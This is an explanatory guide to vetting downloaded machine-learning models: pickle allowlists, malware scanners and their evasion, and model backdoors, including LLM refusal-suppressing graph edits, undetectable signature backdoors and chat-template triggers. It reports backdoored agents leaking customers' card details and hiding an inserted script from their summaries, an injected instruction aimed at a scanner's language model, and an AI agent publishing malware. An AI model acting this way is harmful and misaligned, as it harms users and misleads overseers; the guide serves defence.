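1. If the class has its own method for being rebuilt from a pickle, allow the function that this method names, and add the types of that function's inputs to a queue.
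2. Otherwise, allow the class itself, and add its subclasses and the types of all its attributes to the queue.
3. Take the next class from the queue and repeat, until the queue is empty.

PickleBall produces a list of names that a pickle may import and a much shorter list of functions that it may call. For Ultralytics' YOLO11, the lists contained 1,816 names and 61 functions. Separating them matters because the analysis often allows more classes than a model needs, and importing a class does far less harm than calling an arbitrary function.

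The analysis can also miss something that a model needs, since Python lets programs add attributes to an object at any time. When a pickle imports a name that isn't on the list, PickleBall therefore substitutes a placeholder that does nothing, and raises an error only if code tries to use it. Many models contain leftover training details that aren't used for predictions, and these models load normally.

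Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. It loaded 201 of the harmless models (79.8%), and they gave the same results as with ordinary loading. Weights-only mode loaded 157 (62.3%). Both stopped all the malicious models. PickleBall typically took 14 seconds to analyse a library and added about 2% to the time spent reading each pickle.

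Almost all the improvement came from four libraries. Weights-only mode loaded none of their 95 models, while PickleBall loaded 46. For the other 12 libraries, weights-only mode loaded every model and PickleBall failed on two. YOLO models accounted for 44 of PickleBall's 51 failures, mainly because their files referred to the same code under inconsistent names. Handling those names better could raise PickleBall's success rate considerably.

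PickleBall's perfect score on malicious models is weaker evidence than it looks because none of the samples targeted its own lists of permitted functions. Scanners had already identified 82 of the samples, and the researchers built the other two to get past scanners. An attacker who knew the lists might find a harmful combination of permitted functions, and Kellas and colleagues leave open whether this is possible. The tool also needed manual changes to the source code of five of the 16 libraries, so a small team cannot yet count on using it without extra work.

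### Deciding how to load a model

The team should first look for a format that holds only numbers. If the repository offers safetensors, the team can set `use_safetensors=True` in Transformers so that loading fails if the file is missing, rather than falling back to a pickle. If the team's software requires GGUF, the team should read the chat template and check for data after the last array. For a small scikit-learn model that only makes predictions, such as one that sorts customers' messages by topic, ONNX is a good choice if the model can be converted.

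If the publisher offers only a pickle, the team should use restricted loading, which means weights-only mode in PyTorch 2.10.0 or later. When this mode refuses a file, the error message includes the name of the blocked function or class. The team should add that name to the allowlist only after reading the code behind it. Depending on how the team adds the name, it may remain allowed for every other model the program loads.

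If restricted loading still fails, the team should choose another model or open the file on an isolated machine. A disposable virtual machine works well if it has no passwords or keys, no internet access and no folders shared with other computers. The team can load the pickle there, save the weights as safetensors, copy out only that file and delete the machine.

Malicious code in the pickle may run during this conversion and tamper with the new file. Even then, the safetensors loader on the production server will read only numbers from it, though those weights could still contain a model backdoor.

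Some models cannot be converted because they depend on code stored in the file. If the team uses one anyway, it should keep the model on a machine without credentials the whole time it is in use, because the stored code may not run until a customer asks a question. The chatbot can send the text of each question to that machine and receive an answer, while the order database and the keys to hosted models stay elsewhere.

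## Scanning model files and reading the result

If the shop's team has to use a pickle, it can scan the file before loading it. A model scanner checks for signs that a file would run harmful code and reports a verdict such as "unsafe" or "no issue". Hugging Face scans uploads automatically and shows the verdicts on the repository's pages. The team can run several of the same scanners itself, but none of the scanners checks for model backdoors.

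### Lists of dangerous and harmless functions

Most scanners read a pickle's instructions without executing them and note which functions the file would import. A denylist scanner checks those functions against a list of dangerous ones, such as those that run operating-system commands. ModelScan, from the security company Protect AI, works this way. Picklescan, which Hugging Face runs on uploads, combines a denylist with a list of harmless names and also reports names on neither list.

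A denylist can never be complete, because a pickle can import a function from any Python library on the machine. The security company Trail of Bits demonstrated this by uploading a malicious pickle to a test repository on Hugging Face. According to the company's *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner*, the file could swap the expected model for one from an attacker's server, and Hugging Face's scanners didn't flag it.

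Fickling, the company's own scanner, uses an allowlist of imports. To build it, the developers collected the imports in 3,000 pickle files from popular repositories and kept only those that cannot run code, read or change parts of an object, fetch other Python objects or start another round of deserialization. In their test, Fickling flagged every malicious file and passed 99% of the clean ones. The test was fairly easy because the clean files came from the same hub as the files used to build the allowlist, and the developers made the malicious files by adding attacks to clean ones.

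Lists of names are also weak because a name doesn't show what the file does with the function. The image model YOLO11 uses `getattr`, which fetches a named part of an object, to find one of the model's own functions. An attacker can use `getattr` to reach something dangerous. Qin and colleagues found that ModelScan, Picklescan and Fickling all flagged YOLO11, although it was harmless.

### A trained classifier

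In *SafePickle*, Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026) tried to do without lists. Their scanner calculates the percentage of each type of instruction in a pickle, and a classifier trained on labelled examples uses those percentages to classify the file. The scanner doesn't need information about the library that made the model, and it takes about a millisecond per file.

The researchers labelled 727 pickle files from Hugging Face by hand, 79 of them malicious, and set some aside for testing. The best classifier caught 14 of the 16 malicious test files (87.5%) and wrongly flagged 4 of the 130 harmless ones (3.1%). With so few malicious files in the test, one more miss would have lowered the detection rate by about six points.

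The classifier did much worse on files that another team collected for the study that introduced PickleBall, the tool that builds an allowlist for each library. It caught 93.0% of the malicious files but wrongly flagged 39.2% of the harmless ones. Ohayon and colleagues report an F1 score of 81%, against 76% for PickleBall. F1 combines the share of malicious files caught with the share of flagged files that are actually malicious. The collection has 255 harmless and 82 malicious files, so the published rates give an F1 score below 60%, which contradicts the claimed improvement.

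### Tracing how a file uses a function

DITTO, which Qin and colleagues released in October 2026, examines how a pickle uses each suspicious function. It first lets the framework open the file as usual, so that it finds the same pickles as the real loader. It then steps through their instructions and records each sensitive operation instead of performing it. Finally, it discards the routine steps and gives the rest to a language model, which assesses whether the file does anything beyond rebuilding a model.

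DITTO reduced the 258 steps recorded for one malicious file to two, which import `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code, and call it on text the attacker supplied.

Qin and colleagues tested DITTO on PickleBench, their collection of 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. In three runs it caught every malicious file and wrongly flagged an average of seven harmless ones (0.7%). It took about four seconds per file, compared with a quarter of a second or less for the older scanners.

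DITTO's results depend heavily on the language model it uses. With GPT-4.1 nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, all of them simple demonstrations of an attack. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes. An attacker can also put an instruction in the file for the language model to ignore what follows. DITTO caught such an attack in a preliminary test, but that is little evidence that it would catch an attacker who keeps trying different wording.

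DITTO's explanations can be more useful than its verdicts. In 7 of the 20 false alarms across the three runs, the language model described harmless behaviour but labelled the file malicious. Someone reading the explanation could have dismissed those alarms quickly.

### Running the model under observation

Loading a model from a local file normally doesn't require contacting a server or starting another program. RE-MOAT, the tool in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, loads the model and monitors its system calls. These are the requests a program makes to the operating system to open files, use the network or start programs. It reports anything outside an allowlist of expected actions. Each framework has its own allowlist for loading a model and for making predictions.

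The developers built these allowlists from 600 models they generated themselves and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, checking each new kind of action by hand. Each allowlist has 4 to 21 entries, because models in the same framework behave similarly. The approach works without knowing about a particular attack, and in one test RE-MOAT detected all 31 demonstration attacks, including some that used a Keras flaw that was not yet public.

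In the largest test, RE-MOAT loaded 77,974 PyTorch and Keras files from Hugging Face and flagged 23. The developers inspected all 23 and confirmed they were malicious. Nobody inspected the other 77,951, so the test shows that false alarms are rare but not how many attacks RE-MOAT missed. The test also left out about 12% of the downloaded files because they needed extra software to load.

A smaller test used the PickleBall collection, with a few corrections. RE-MOAT missed 21 of 80 malicious files (26.2%) by the original labels. The developers then relabelled all 21 as harmless, which reduced the misses to zero. Their reason was that 18 of the files only printed a message or did something similar, and the other three could do no damage as they stood. Relabelling them makes sense for a tool that looks for damage, but a file that prints a message while loading can run code, and the shop's team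 would want to know about it.

Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) also ran models in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, but looked for a fixed set of suspicious actions. In RE-MOAT's comparison, their tool missed 47.5% of the files originally labeled malicious. An allowlist seems to work better here, because there are far fewer things a model should do than things an attacker might try.

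Observing a model file reveals only what it does during the test. A Windows attack may do nothing on a Linux test machine, and RE-MOAT's developers left three such files out of the smaller test. An attack triggered by a prediction won't appear if the test only loads the model. Malware could also detect that it is being observed and stay inactive. RE-MOAT has no defence against this, though its developers knew of no model file that did it.

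### Comparing the test results

| Scanner | Harmless and malicious files in the test | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 959 and 92 | 8.4% | 4.9% | Qin and colleagues |
| ModelScan | 254 and 80 | 8.8% | 6.3% | *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis* |
| Picklescan | 959 and 92 | 0% | 28.7% | Qin and colleagues |
| Fickling | Clean files, and copies with added attacks | 0% | 1% | Trail of Bits |
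| Fickling | 254 and 80 | 0% | 37.8% | *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis* |
| Fickling | 959 and 92 | 1.2% | 99.5% | Qin and colleagues |
| SafePickle | 130 and 16 | 12.5% | 3.1% | Ohayon and colleagues |
| SafePickle | 255 and 82 | 7.0% | 39.2% | Ohayon and colleagues |
| DITTO | 959 and 92 | 0% | 0.7% | Qin and colleagues |
| RE-MOAT | 254 and 80 | 26.2% | 0% | *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis* |

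Reported false-alarm rates for Fickling range from 1% to 99.5%, probably in large part because the testers used different settings. Qin and colleagues used the default allowlist, which permits only a few of Python's built-in names, whereas Trail of Bits tested a longer list made for machine-learning models. Ohayon and colleagues found that ModelScan flagged every harmless file in the PickleBall collection, while RE-MOAT's developers measured a false-alarm rate of 6.3% on nearly the same files. A team should therefore try a scanner on a few models it already trusts, with the settings it plans to use.

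The percentages from Qin and colleagues also leave out files that a scanner failed to read. ModelScan could not scan 218 of the 1,051 files in PickleBench. When those files are included, it flagged only 76 of the 92 malicious files. Another limitation is that all the table's results for DITTO, SafePickle and RE-MOAT come from the tools' own developers.

### How attacks get past scanners

In 2025, researchers found two malicious models on Hugging Face that the hub's scanners had not marked as unsafe. heise online's *Hugging Face* reports that ClamAV, a general antivirus program, and Protect AI's scanner found no problem, and that Picklescan apparently didn't recognise the file as a pickle. The attackers had deliberately broken the pickles. Python carries out a pickle's instructions as it reads them, so malicious code near the beginning runs before the loader reaches the broken part and reports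 an error. A scanner that requires a complete, well-formed pickle may stop without reporting a result.

A scanner can also miss a pickle because it searches a model file differently from the framework. In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026) identified 22 ways five frameworks load pickles, 19 of which existing scanners missed entirely. They also found 133 functions that an attacker could misuse. Nearly all of these got past the scanners in general, and 89% got past even the best one. They attribute the misses to scanners' incomplete coverage of the places pickles can be and the functions that are dangerous.

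They reported the gaps to the scanners' makers, who acknowledged them, but some remained. Qin and colleagues tried ModelScan, Picklescan and Fickling on seven of the study's example files, and none of the three could scan any of them. DITTO handled the files because it uses the framework's own loader to find the pickles.

Even a complete scan of a model file does not cover the other files in its repository, such as the script in the fake Privacy Filter repository that HiddenLayer found. In November 2026, the security company JFrog found malicious repositories that an AI agent had published. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that one contained code but no weights, and that Hugging Face gave no warning about it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

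### Testing Hugging Face's labels

Digregorio and colleagues tested the scanners on Hugging Face's hub with files that exploited the six flaws they had discovered in Keras and Skops. They uploaded the files with Hugging Face's permission, several weeks after the flaws became public. For comparison, they also uploaded Keras models with and without Lambda layers. Hugging Face labelled each file with the most severe result from any scanner.

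| File | Protect AI | JFrog | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious Keras file that names an outside function as a layer | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| Malicious Keras file that turns off safe mode | Suspicious | Stuck in the queue | None |
| Malicious Keras file with a Lambda layer, current format | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Malicious Keras file with a Lambda layer, older format | No result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
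| Two malicious Skops files | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
| Malicious pickle disguised as a Skops file | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Harmless Keras files with a Lambda layer, both formats | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Harmless Keras files without a Lambda layer, both formats | No issue | No issue | Safe |

ClamAV reported no issue for any of the files. Picklescan classed all of them as "not a pickle", but one was a pickle, which it missed because it relied on the file's name.

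The two malicious Skops files got the label "Safe" because none of the scanners supported the format. Readers might have guessed this from JFrog's result, "not a model", but they could take "no issue" to mean that a scanner had checked the file and found nothing. The missing support is more surprising because Hugging Face had introduced Skops as a secure way to share models.

Protect AI and JFrog made the opposite error on the harmless files with Lambda layers. Protect AI's rule flagged any Lambda layer, whatever it did, and JFrog wrongly reported malicious code in the layer. Taking the most severe verdict helped with several real attacks that only one scanner caught, but it also marked a harmless model as unsafe whenever a single scanner wrongly flagged it.

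The test covered only a few files, and the scanners may have improved since. Its results still matter because users put a lot of trust in scanning. In the researchers' survey, 39 of 53 people said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub that scans its files.

### How common malicious models are

Digregorio and colleagues cite a study that monitored Hugging Face for three months and found 91 malicious models. By contrast, Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. The company had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories by 1 April 2025.

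These numbers measure different things. Protect AI counted matches with its rules, about seven for each flagged model, and even a harmless Lambda layer can trigger a match. The study counted only models that its researchers judged malicious. Protect AI's total also covers a much longer period. The Next Web (2026) repeated Protect AI's numbers in May 2026 and wrote that the problem had grown, but a total from April 2025 can't show what happened afterwards.

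Counts published in 2026 are much closer to 91 than to 352,000. RE-MOAT's 23 malicious files among 77,974 are about one in 3,400. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that 226,310 repositories contained GGUF files. Düzgün found five malicious ones, or about one in 45,000. Another study that ran models to observe them, *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026), reports four real malware samples. One gave an attacker remote control of the victim's machine, and Hugging Face removed that model within two days.

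All of these counts are minimums, because researchers can count only the attacks their methods detect, and a search misses any malware the hub has already removed. The counts still suggest that confirmed malicious models are rare, which greatly affects how likely a flagged model is to be malicious.

### Why most alarms can be false

Consider an illustrative example with one million model files, 100 of them malicious. A scanner catches all 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

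- False alarms: 1% of 999,900 harmless files, or 9,999
- Real alarms: 100
- Share of alarms that are real: 100 out of 10,099, or about one in a hundred

The scanner clears 99% of harmless files and flags every malicious one, yet 99 of every 100 alarms are false. There are so many harmless files that the 1% flagged by mistake far outnumber the malicious ones.

Qin and colleagues looked at 8,859 recent pickle files from popular repositories and found that Hugging Face had marked 21 of them "unsafe". They inspected all 21 by hand, and none was malicious. Most were versions of YOLO models that used `getattr` legitimately.

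Differences in the base rate, the share of files that are malicious, can also make test scores misleading. About 9% of the files in PickleBench are malicious, which is high enough that about 93% of DITTO's alarms there were real. With the same error rates on the million files in the example, DITTO would raise about 7,000 false alarms, and only 1.4% of its alarms would be real.

The chance that an alarm is real depends on where the file came from. Suppose the team scans only models from new accounts whose model cards tell users to run a script, and one in a hundred of those is malicious. Among 10,000 such files, the example's scanner would raise 100 real alarms and 99 false ones, so each alarm would have about an even chance of being real.

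### What a missed attack means for a clean file

If the scanner catches only 90 of the 100 malicious files, the other ten get a clean result, along with 989,901 harmless files. A file marked clean then has about a one in 99,000 chance of being malicious, compared with one in 10,000 before the scan.

That is an improvement, but the figure is an average over all the files. If the scanner doesn't support a file's format, it catches no attacks in that format, and the chance stays at one in 10,000. An attacker can also download the free scanners and keep changing a file until none of them flags it, so a clean result is almost no evidence against an attack prepared this way.

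A clean scan also does not limit the damage from malicious code the scanner missed, so it does not justify turning off restricted loading or moving an untrusted pickle file off its isolated machine.

### What to do with each result

If a scanner marks a file "unsafe", the team should not load it until someone finds out why. The report may name a specific function or only a broad category, such as a Lambda layer. If the repository also offers safetensors, the team can use that instead of the pickle. Otherwise, someone can list the pickle's instructions with `pickletools` and check what the file does with the function. Fetching part of the model is normal, but running a command or opening a network connection is not. If nobody on the team can tell, it is safer to choose another model. If someone has already loaded the file, the team should keep the machine off the network during the investigation.

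"Suspicious" usually means that a file contains something a scanner doesn't recognise or considers risky. Hugging Face's similar label, "caution", appeared on 2,998 of the 8,859 recent pickle files, about a third, so rejecting every such file would rule out many useful models. The team can look up the name that caused the warning and try restricted loading. A team that adopts a few models a year can investigate every warning by hand, which a hub with millions of files can't do, so the team can use a stricter scanner.

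If the result is "no issue", the team should check which scanners ran and confirm that they support the file's format and that the result applies to the commit it has pinned. It can then continue with the other checks on the repository and load the file with the usual restrictions.

The team should treat a file as unscanned by a tool if the result is "not supported", "not a pickle", "not a model" or empty, or if the scan is stuck in the queue. "Not a pickle" is reassuring only if the file really is in a format that cannot hold code, which its name alone does not prove. The team can look for a scanner that supports the format or ask the publisher for a safetensors version. If neither is available, it can load the file and make several predictions on an isolated machine while watching for network connections and new programs.

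## Looking for backdoors planted in a model's behaviour

A model file can pass every scan for harmful code and still contain a model backdoor. To define one formally, let f be the clean model and g the altered one. Let x be an ordinary input, x + t the same input with the trigger t added, and y′ the output the attacker wants. The altered model has a backdoor if:

- g(x) = f(x) for ordinary inputs
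- g(x + t) = y′

The first condition holds only approximately, because planting a backdoor often slightly reduces the model's accuracy. Ordinary tests check only this condition, since the testers don't know the trigger. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) uses a broader definition, in which the trigger switches the model to a second task and the output the attacker wants can depend on the input. The trigger can also be something that occurs naturally in inputs, such as a name that customers mention in reviews.

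The best-known way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data with examples that pair the trigger with the output the attacker wants. An attacker can instead tamper with the software that trains, converts or runs the model.

### Training code with a hidden goal

During training, a program repeatedly calculates the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov showed that an attacker who can edit only this calculation can plant a backdoor. The altered code adds the trigger to copies of the training inputs, labels them with the attacker's output and replaces the normal loss with:

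`ℓ_blind = α₀·ℓ_m + α₁·ℓ_m* + α₂·ℓ_ev`

Here ℓ_m is the normal loss, and ℓ_m* is the loss on the copies with the trigger. The optional ℓ_ev is lower when the model looks normal to a particular backdoor detector. The attacker never sees the training data or the finished model, so can't choose good values for the three α weights in advance. To make the model learn both tasks, the code calculates the weights during training, keeping them non-negative and making them add up to 1.

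| Model's task | Trigger | Normal accuracy, without and with the attack | Attacker's answer to triggered inputs, without and with the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise objects in photos | One changed pixel | 69.1% and 68.9% | 0% and 99% |
| Count faces in photos | One changed pixel | 87.3% and 86.9% | 4% and 62% |
| Judge whether film reviews are positive | The name "Ed Wood" | 91.4% and 91.3% | 53% and 98% |

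A backdoor can make a model perform a very different task from its official one. When the attacker changed the pixel, the face-counting model's output identified which of four chosen people was in the photo instead of giving the number of faces.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also evaded three kinds of defence by including ℓ_ev, while the model's normal accuracy fell by at most 0.9 percentage points. One defence searched for small triggers, another examined which part of an image the model relied on, and the third limited the influence of unusual training examples.

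A person can find this attack by reading the code that calculates the loss. Automated tests were unlikely to catch it in 2020, because those in the three most popular PyTorch code repositories checked only the shape of the result, not its value. The researchers also proposed comparing the graph of operations that the training program performs with a signed copy. The attack's hidden loss terms require extra passes through the model, which change the graph. The training program can make this comparison at every step, since an attack that runs only occasionally can still work. This check relies on the attacker having changed only the loss calculation.

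The shop's team can use these checks if it trains a model on its own customer conversations. It can't apply them to Alibaba's original training of Qwen, which it has no way to observe.

### Backdoors in the architecture

Further training may weaken a backdoor stored in the weights, and replacing all the weights removes it. Neither step reliably removes a backdoor built into the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers and connections).

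In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) added a connection that carried the original image directly to a layer near the end of an image classifier. A few standard operations along this connection detected a tiny black-and-white checkerboard. If the checkerboard was present, they added a value to the later layer large enough to overwhelm the normal signal. Otherwise they added almost nothing, so the model trained normally.

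On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, the altered model classified 80.2% of ordinary images correctly but 10.0% of images with the checkerboard, which is no better than guessing. The researchers then discarded the weights and trained the same architecture on photos of faces. This removed two backdoors that other methods had stored in weights, but the architectural backdoor still reduced accuracy to chance.

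This attack threatens teams that copy a model's definition from someone else's repository, even if they train the model themselves. The attacker could make the model fail but couldn't choose which wrong answer it gave, because the weights that would process the signal didn't exist yet. The backdoor also needed a direct path from the input to a late layer, which a reviewer can look for.

An attacker who edits a finished model has more control. In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) added a backdoor to the ONNX graphs of the language models Phi-3 mini and Llama 3.2 3B. They compared the models' internal values on 100 harmless and 100 harmful requests to find a pattern associated with refusal. They added operations that suppressed this pattern whenever a prompt contained the trigger word. The original models complied with none of the harmful requests in a standard test, while the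 altered ones complied with 62% and 70%. The extra operations slowed the models by only about 1.2%.

Comparing the weights with the publisher's would not reveal this backdoor. Schulz and colleagues recommend hashing the whole graph and comparing it with a trusted copy. If the publisher doesn't offer an ONNX file, the team can make a trusted copy by converting the publisher's original weights. A different version of the conversion software may produce a slightly different graph, so someone has to examine the differences.

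Without a trusted copy, the reviewer has to decide whether an unusual operation belongs in the model. Tools could help, but their accuracy is hard to measure. The 2025 survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* found no mainstream collection of test models with the malicious parts labelled.

### A trigger that testing cannot find

Someone who tried enough inputs might eventually stumble on a checkerboard or a single word. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that an attacker can make this practically impossible. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company plants the backdoor with a digital signature scheme, the same kind of mathematics that publishers use to sign software:

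1. The company creates a private key and a public key.
2. It adds a component to the model that treats one part of each loan application as a message and another part as its signature. The component uses the public key to check whether they match.
3. If the signature is invalid, the model gives its normal decision. If it is valid, the model gives the decision the company wants.
4. To get an application approved, the company calculates a valid signature and hides it in details that nobody would notice, such as the last digits of the requested amount.

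The theorem applies to any training procedure. If nobody can forge signatures, then no efficient program that only submits inputs and reads outputs can tell the backdoored model and the original apart. The two models give different answers only when an input contains a valid signature, so a tester who found such an input would have forged one. Seeing other people's altered applications doesn't help the tester produce a new one.

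The paper also describes a simpler version that uses a secret checksum of n bits. Random testing fails against it because a given input has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of passing the checksum, which is about one in 10³⁰ for 100 bits.

The theorem assumes that unforgeable signatures exist, as does most of modern cryptography. It also assumes that the tester has limited computing power and that the attacker supplies the finished model. The input also needs room for a signature that people won't notice. A photo or a long form has plenty, but a short typed question may not.

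Even under the theorem, someone who can open the model can examine the added component. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that this inspector may be able to tell that the model has a backdoor, although the inspector still couldn't produce an input that triggers it. A team can therefore reject a model because it contains an unexplained component, without finding the trigger. A team that can reach a model only through a hosted API cannot make this inspection.

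*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the result to inspectors who have the whole model. In this construction, the supplier obfuscates the network by rewriting it so that nobody can work out what its parts do. Publishers of open models don't normally do this.

Further training won't reliably remove a backdoor, because an attacker can build the signature check so that training leaves it unchanged. Another defence adds random noise to each input several times and averages the model's answers. Noise larger than the attacker's changes can destroy a hidden signature, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can prepare for it.

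### Tampered random numbers

Training software needs random numbers, for example to set a new model's initial weights. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that, for some simple networks, a supplier who controls these numbers can plant a backdoor. The supplier can still run exactly the training program the customer asked for, on the customer's own data. No efficient program can detect the backdoor, even given the finished weights and the training data.

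This proof covers networks with one hidden layer whose random weights stay fixed during training. Language models have many layers, and training changes all of them, so the result doesn't carry over directly. With this backdoor, anyone who sees one triggered input can also work out the change and apply it to other inputs, which the signature version prevents.

An attacker can also use random numbers against defences. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) describes an attack on randomised smoothing, a defence that adds noise and averages the answers. The researchers hid the attack in a random-number generator, using only very small changes to the numbers. The statistical tests recommended by NIST, the US standards agency, failed to detect it. A generator that passes these tests may therefore still be unsafe, so a team should also check where the generator's code came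 from.

A customer who pays a supplier to train a model can provide the random numbers used in training. Several independent servers can also generate them together, which works as long as at least one server is honest. Either way, the customer also needs proof that the supplier used those numbers, and producing that proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself.

### Backdoors that appear after compilation

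A deep-learning compiler translates a model into faster code for a particular processor. An attacker who modifies the compiler can make it insert a backdoor, as in the 2024 ImpNet attack. Downloading an official compiler and checking its signature protects against a modified compiler.

*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) found that an official, unmodified compiler can also activate a backdoor. Computers round the results of most calculations with fractions, so (a + b) + c can differ very slightly from a + (b + c). Compilers rearrange calculations to save time, which changes the rounding. In the paper's tests of normal models, this changed outputs by less than one part in a million and never changed the final decision.

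Their attack magnifies these differences. Many models have activation layers, which pass on a value only if it is above a threshold. The attacker chooses a trigger and a threshold so that the value the trigger produces is just below the threshold in the original model and just above it in the compiled one. The attacker then trains the remaining layers to give the wrong answer when that value gets through.

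Chen and colleagues tested six image models with three compilers on two kinds of processor. Before compilation, the trigger worked no more often than chance, and four backdoor detectors found nothing unusual. After compilation, it worked at least 96.6% of the time. The attack also worked on two language models that classify text.

Comparing the two versions' answers to the same test inputs would not have raised suspicion, because they agreed on at least 99.9% of ordinary inputs. Testing with a different compiler is also unreliable. One of the researchers' backdoors worked 99.8% of the time with PyTorch's compiler on a graphics processor, but no better than chance in five other setups.

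A team can still catch the attack when somebody uses it, because the trigger affects only the compiled version. For important decisions, the team can run live requests through both versions and investigate any disagreement. This works well for a classifier, such as one that screens payments for fraud, but is harder with a chatbot, whose wording can change for harmless reasons. Running only the uncompiled model avoids the problem but loses the speed gained by compiling.

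Fine-tuning before compilation weakened the backdoor but did not remove it. In two models with ten classes, the trigger still worked 24% and 18% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing.

Chen and colleagues also examined 100 of the most downloaded image models on Hugging Face, with no attacker involved. In 31 of them, they found patterns that reliably changed the model's answer after compilation. The patterns were large, and they found them by searching for images for which the model scored two answers almost equally. Compilation can therefore change a model's answer in borderline cases, but this isn't evidence that anyone planted a backdoor in those models.

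### Quantization

Quantization shrinks a model by storing each weight with fewer digits, so many different weights round to the same value. An attacker can exploit this by first preparing a quantized model that behaves badly, then adjusting the full-precision version until it behaves well, while making sure every weight still rounds to the same value. A team that tests the full-precision model finds nothing wrong, but the bad behaviour returns when the team quantizes it. Chen and colleagues cite several such attacks from 2021 onwards, including one on language models by Egashira and colleagues in 2024.

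A team should therefore run its tests and scans on the quantized file it will use. Comparing the quantized model's answers with the full-precision model's can reveal bad behaviour that appears on ordinary inputs, such as insecure code in answer to a normal programming question. The comparison will miss behaviour that needs a trigger, unless the test inputs happen to contain that trigger.

Users who quantize a publisher's weights themselves avoid quantized copies that a volunteer has tampered with, but they are still vulnerable if the publisher designed the weights to behave maliciously once quantized.

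### Chat templates and wrappers

An attacker can also leave the model untouched and edit its chat template to add a hidden instruction when a message contains a trigger. Criminals did this in the GGUF files that Düzgün found.

In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models from seven families with clean and altered chat templates, with and without a trigger phrase, using 500 factual questions for each combination. The phrase was "please answer precisely", which a user might well type anyway. Average accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when the altered template and the phrase were used together, but either one alone made almost no difference.

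Many of the wrong answers sounded reasonable. For example, one model answered that Nikola Tesla's father had planned a career in medicine for him, when the correct answer was the priesthood. In another test, the models included the attacker's link in 90% of triggered answers when the template contained an instruction to use a visible link. Results were similar in four programs for running models, including vLLM.

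The consequences are worse when the model can act. In all four triggered trials, a shopping agent sent the customer's name, address and card details to the attacker's server and then completed the purchase normally. A coding agent added the attacker's script to a website after a developer asked it to "make it production ready", and didn't mention the script in its summary.

Defences against malicious instructions in web pages or emails didn't solve the problem, because the template puts its instruction where the operator's legitimate instructions normally go. One defence reduced the attack's success rate with a Mistral model from 83% to 36%, but it also stopped the agent from completing any of its normal tasks. Hugging Face's scanners raised no warning about the altered files. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar attack on language models that classify text, which also leaves the weights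 unchanged.

This is one of the easiest model backdoors to check for, because a template is readable text. A team can extract it from the downloaded file and compare it line by line with the one in the publisher's repository. Someone has to read each change, because people also edit templates for harmless reasons, such as fixing errors or adding safety instructions. Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates among about 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026. A hub could realistically review that many and flag any new one. Automatic searches for suspicious patterns would also help, but an attacker who expects them can disguise the added lines.

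The same risk applies to wrappers, the programs that prepare a model's input and process its output. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) built a wrapper that altered answers only if the wrapper contained a hidden marker and its settings file contained matching values. The attack was hard to recognise from either file alone. They tried it with 15 models, including hosted ones, using harmless changes such as an added banner. In the five main tests, the change appeared in 91% to 100% of answers, and in 68% to 82% after they applied various defences.

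The experiment shows little about the models, since a wrapper can rewrite any text that passes through it. The attack also needed a secret key on the machine running the wrapper, so an attacker who only publishes files would need a way to put it there. Arif and colleagues found that signing only the weights does not prevent the attack, while a signature covering the weights, wrapper and settings together blocks it.

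### Tools that search for triggers

If the backdoor is in the weights and the team has no clean copy to compare them with, the team can search for the trigger. Researchers released several tools for this in 2026, mostly tested on small collections of models in which researchers had planted backdoors.

Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner has a model generate text without a prompt, in the hope that it will repeat fragments of the training examples that planted the backdoor. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to give one fixed output. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true rate could be as high as 20%. It also found working triggers in most of the six models trained to write insecure code. It may miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

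*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes such a miss. The researchers planted a backdoor that responded to messages showing an obsession with a fictional series, such as Harry Potter. They then had the model generate 512 texts. Only one was related to the backdoor, and even that one wouldn't have triggered it. The experiment tested only the scanner's basic idea, on one model, but it suggests that a trigger based on tone or topic is much harder to find than a fixed phrase.

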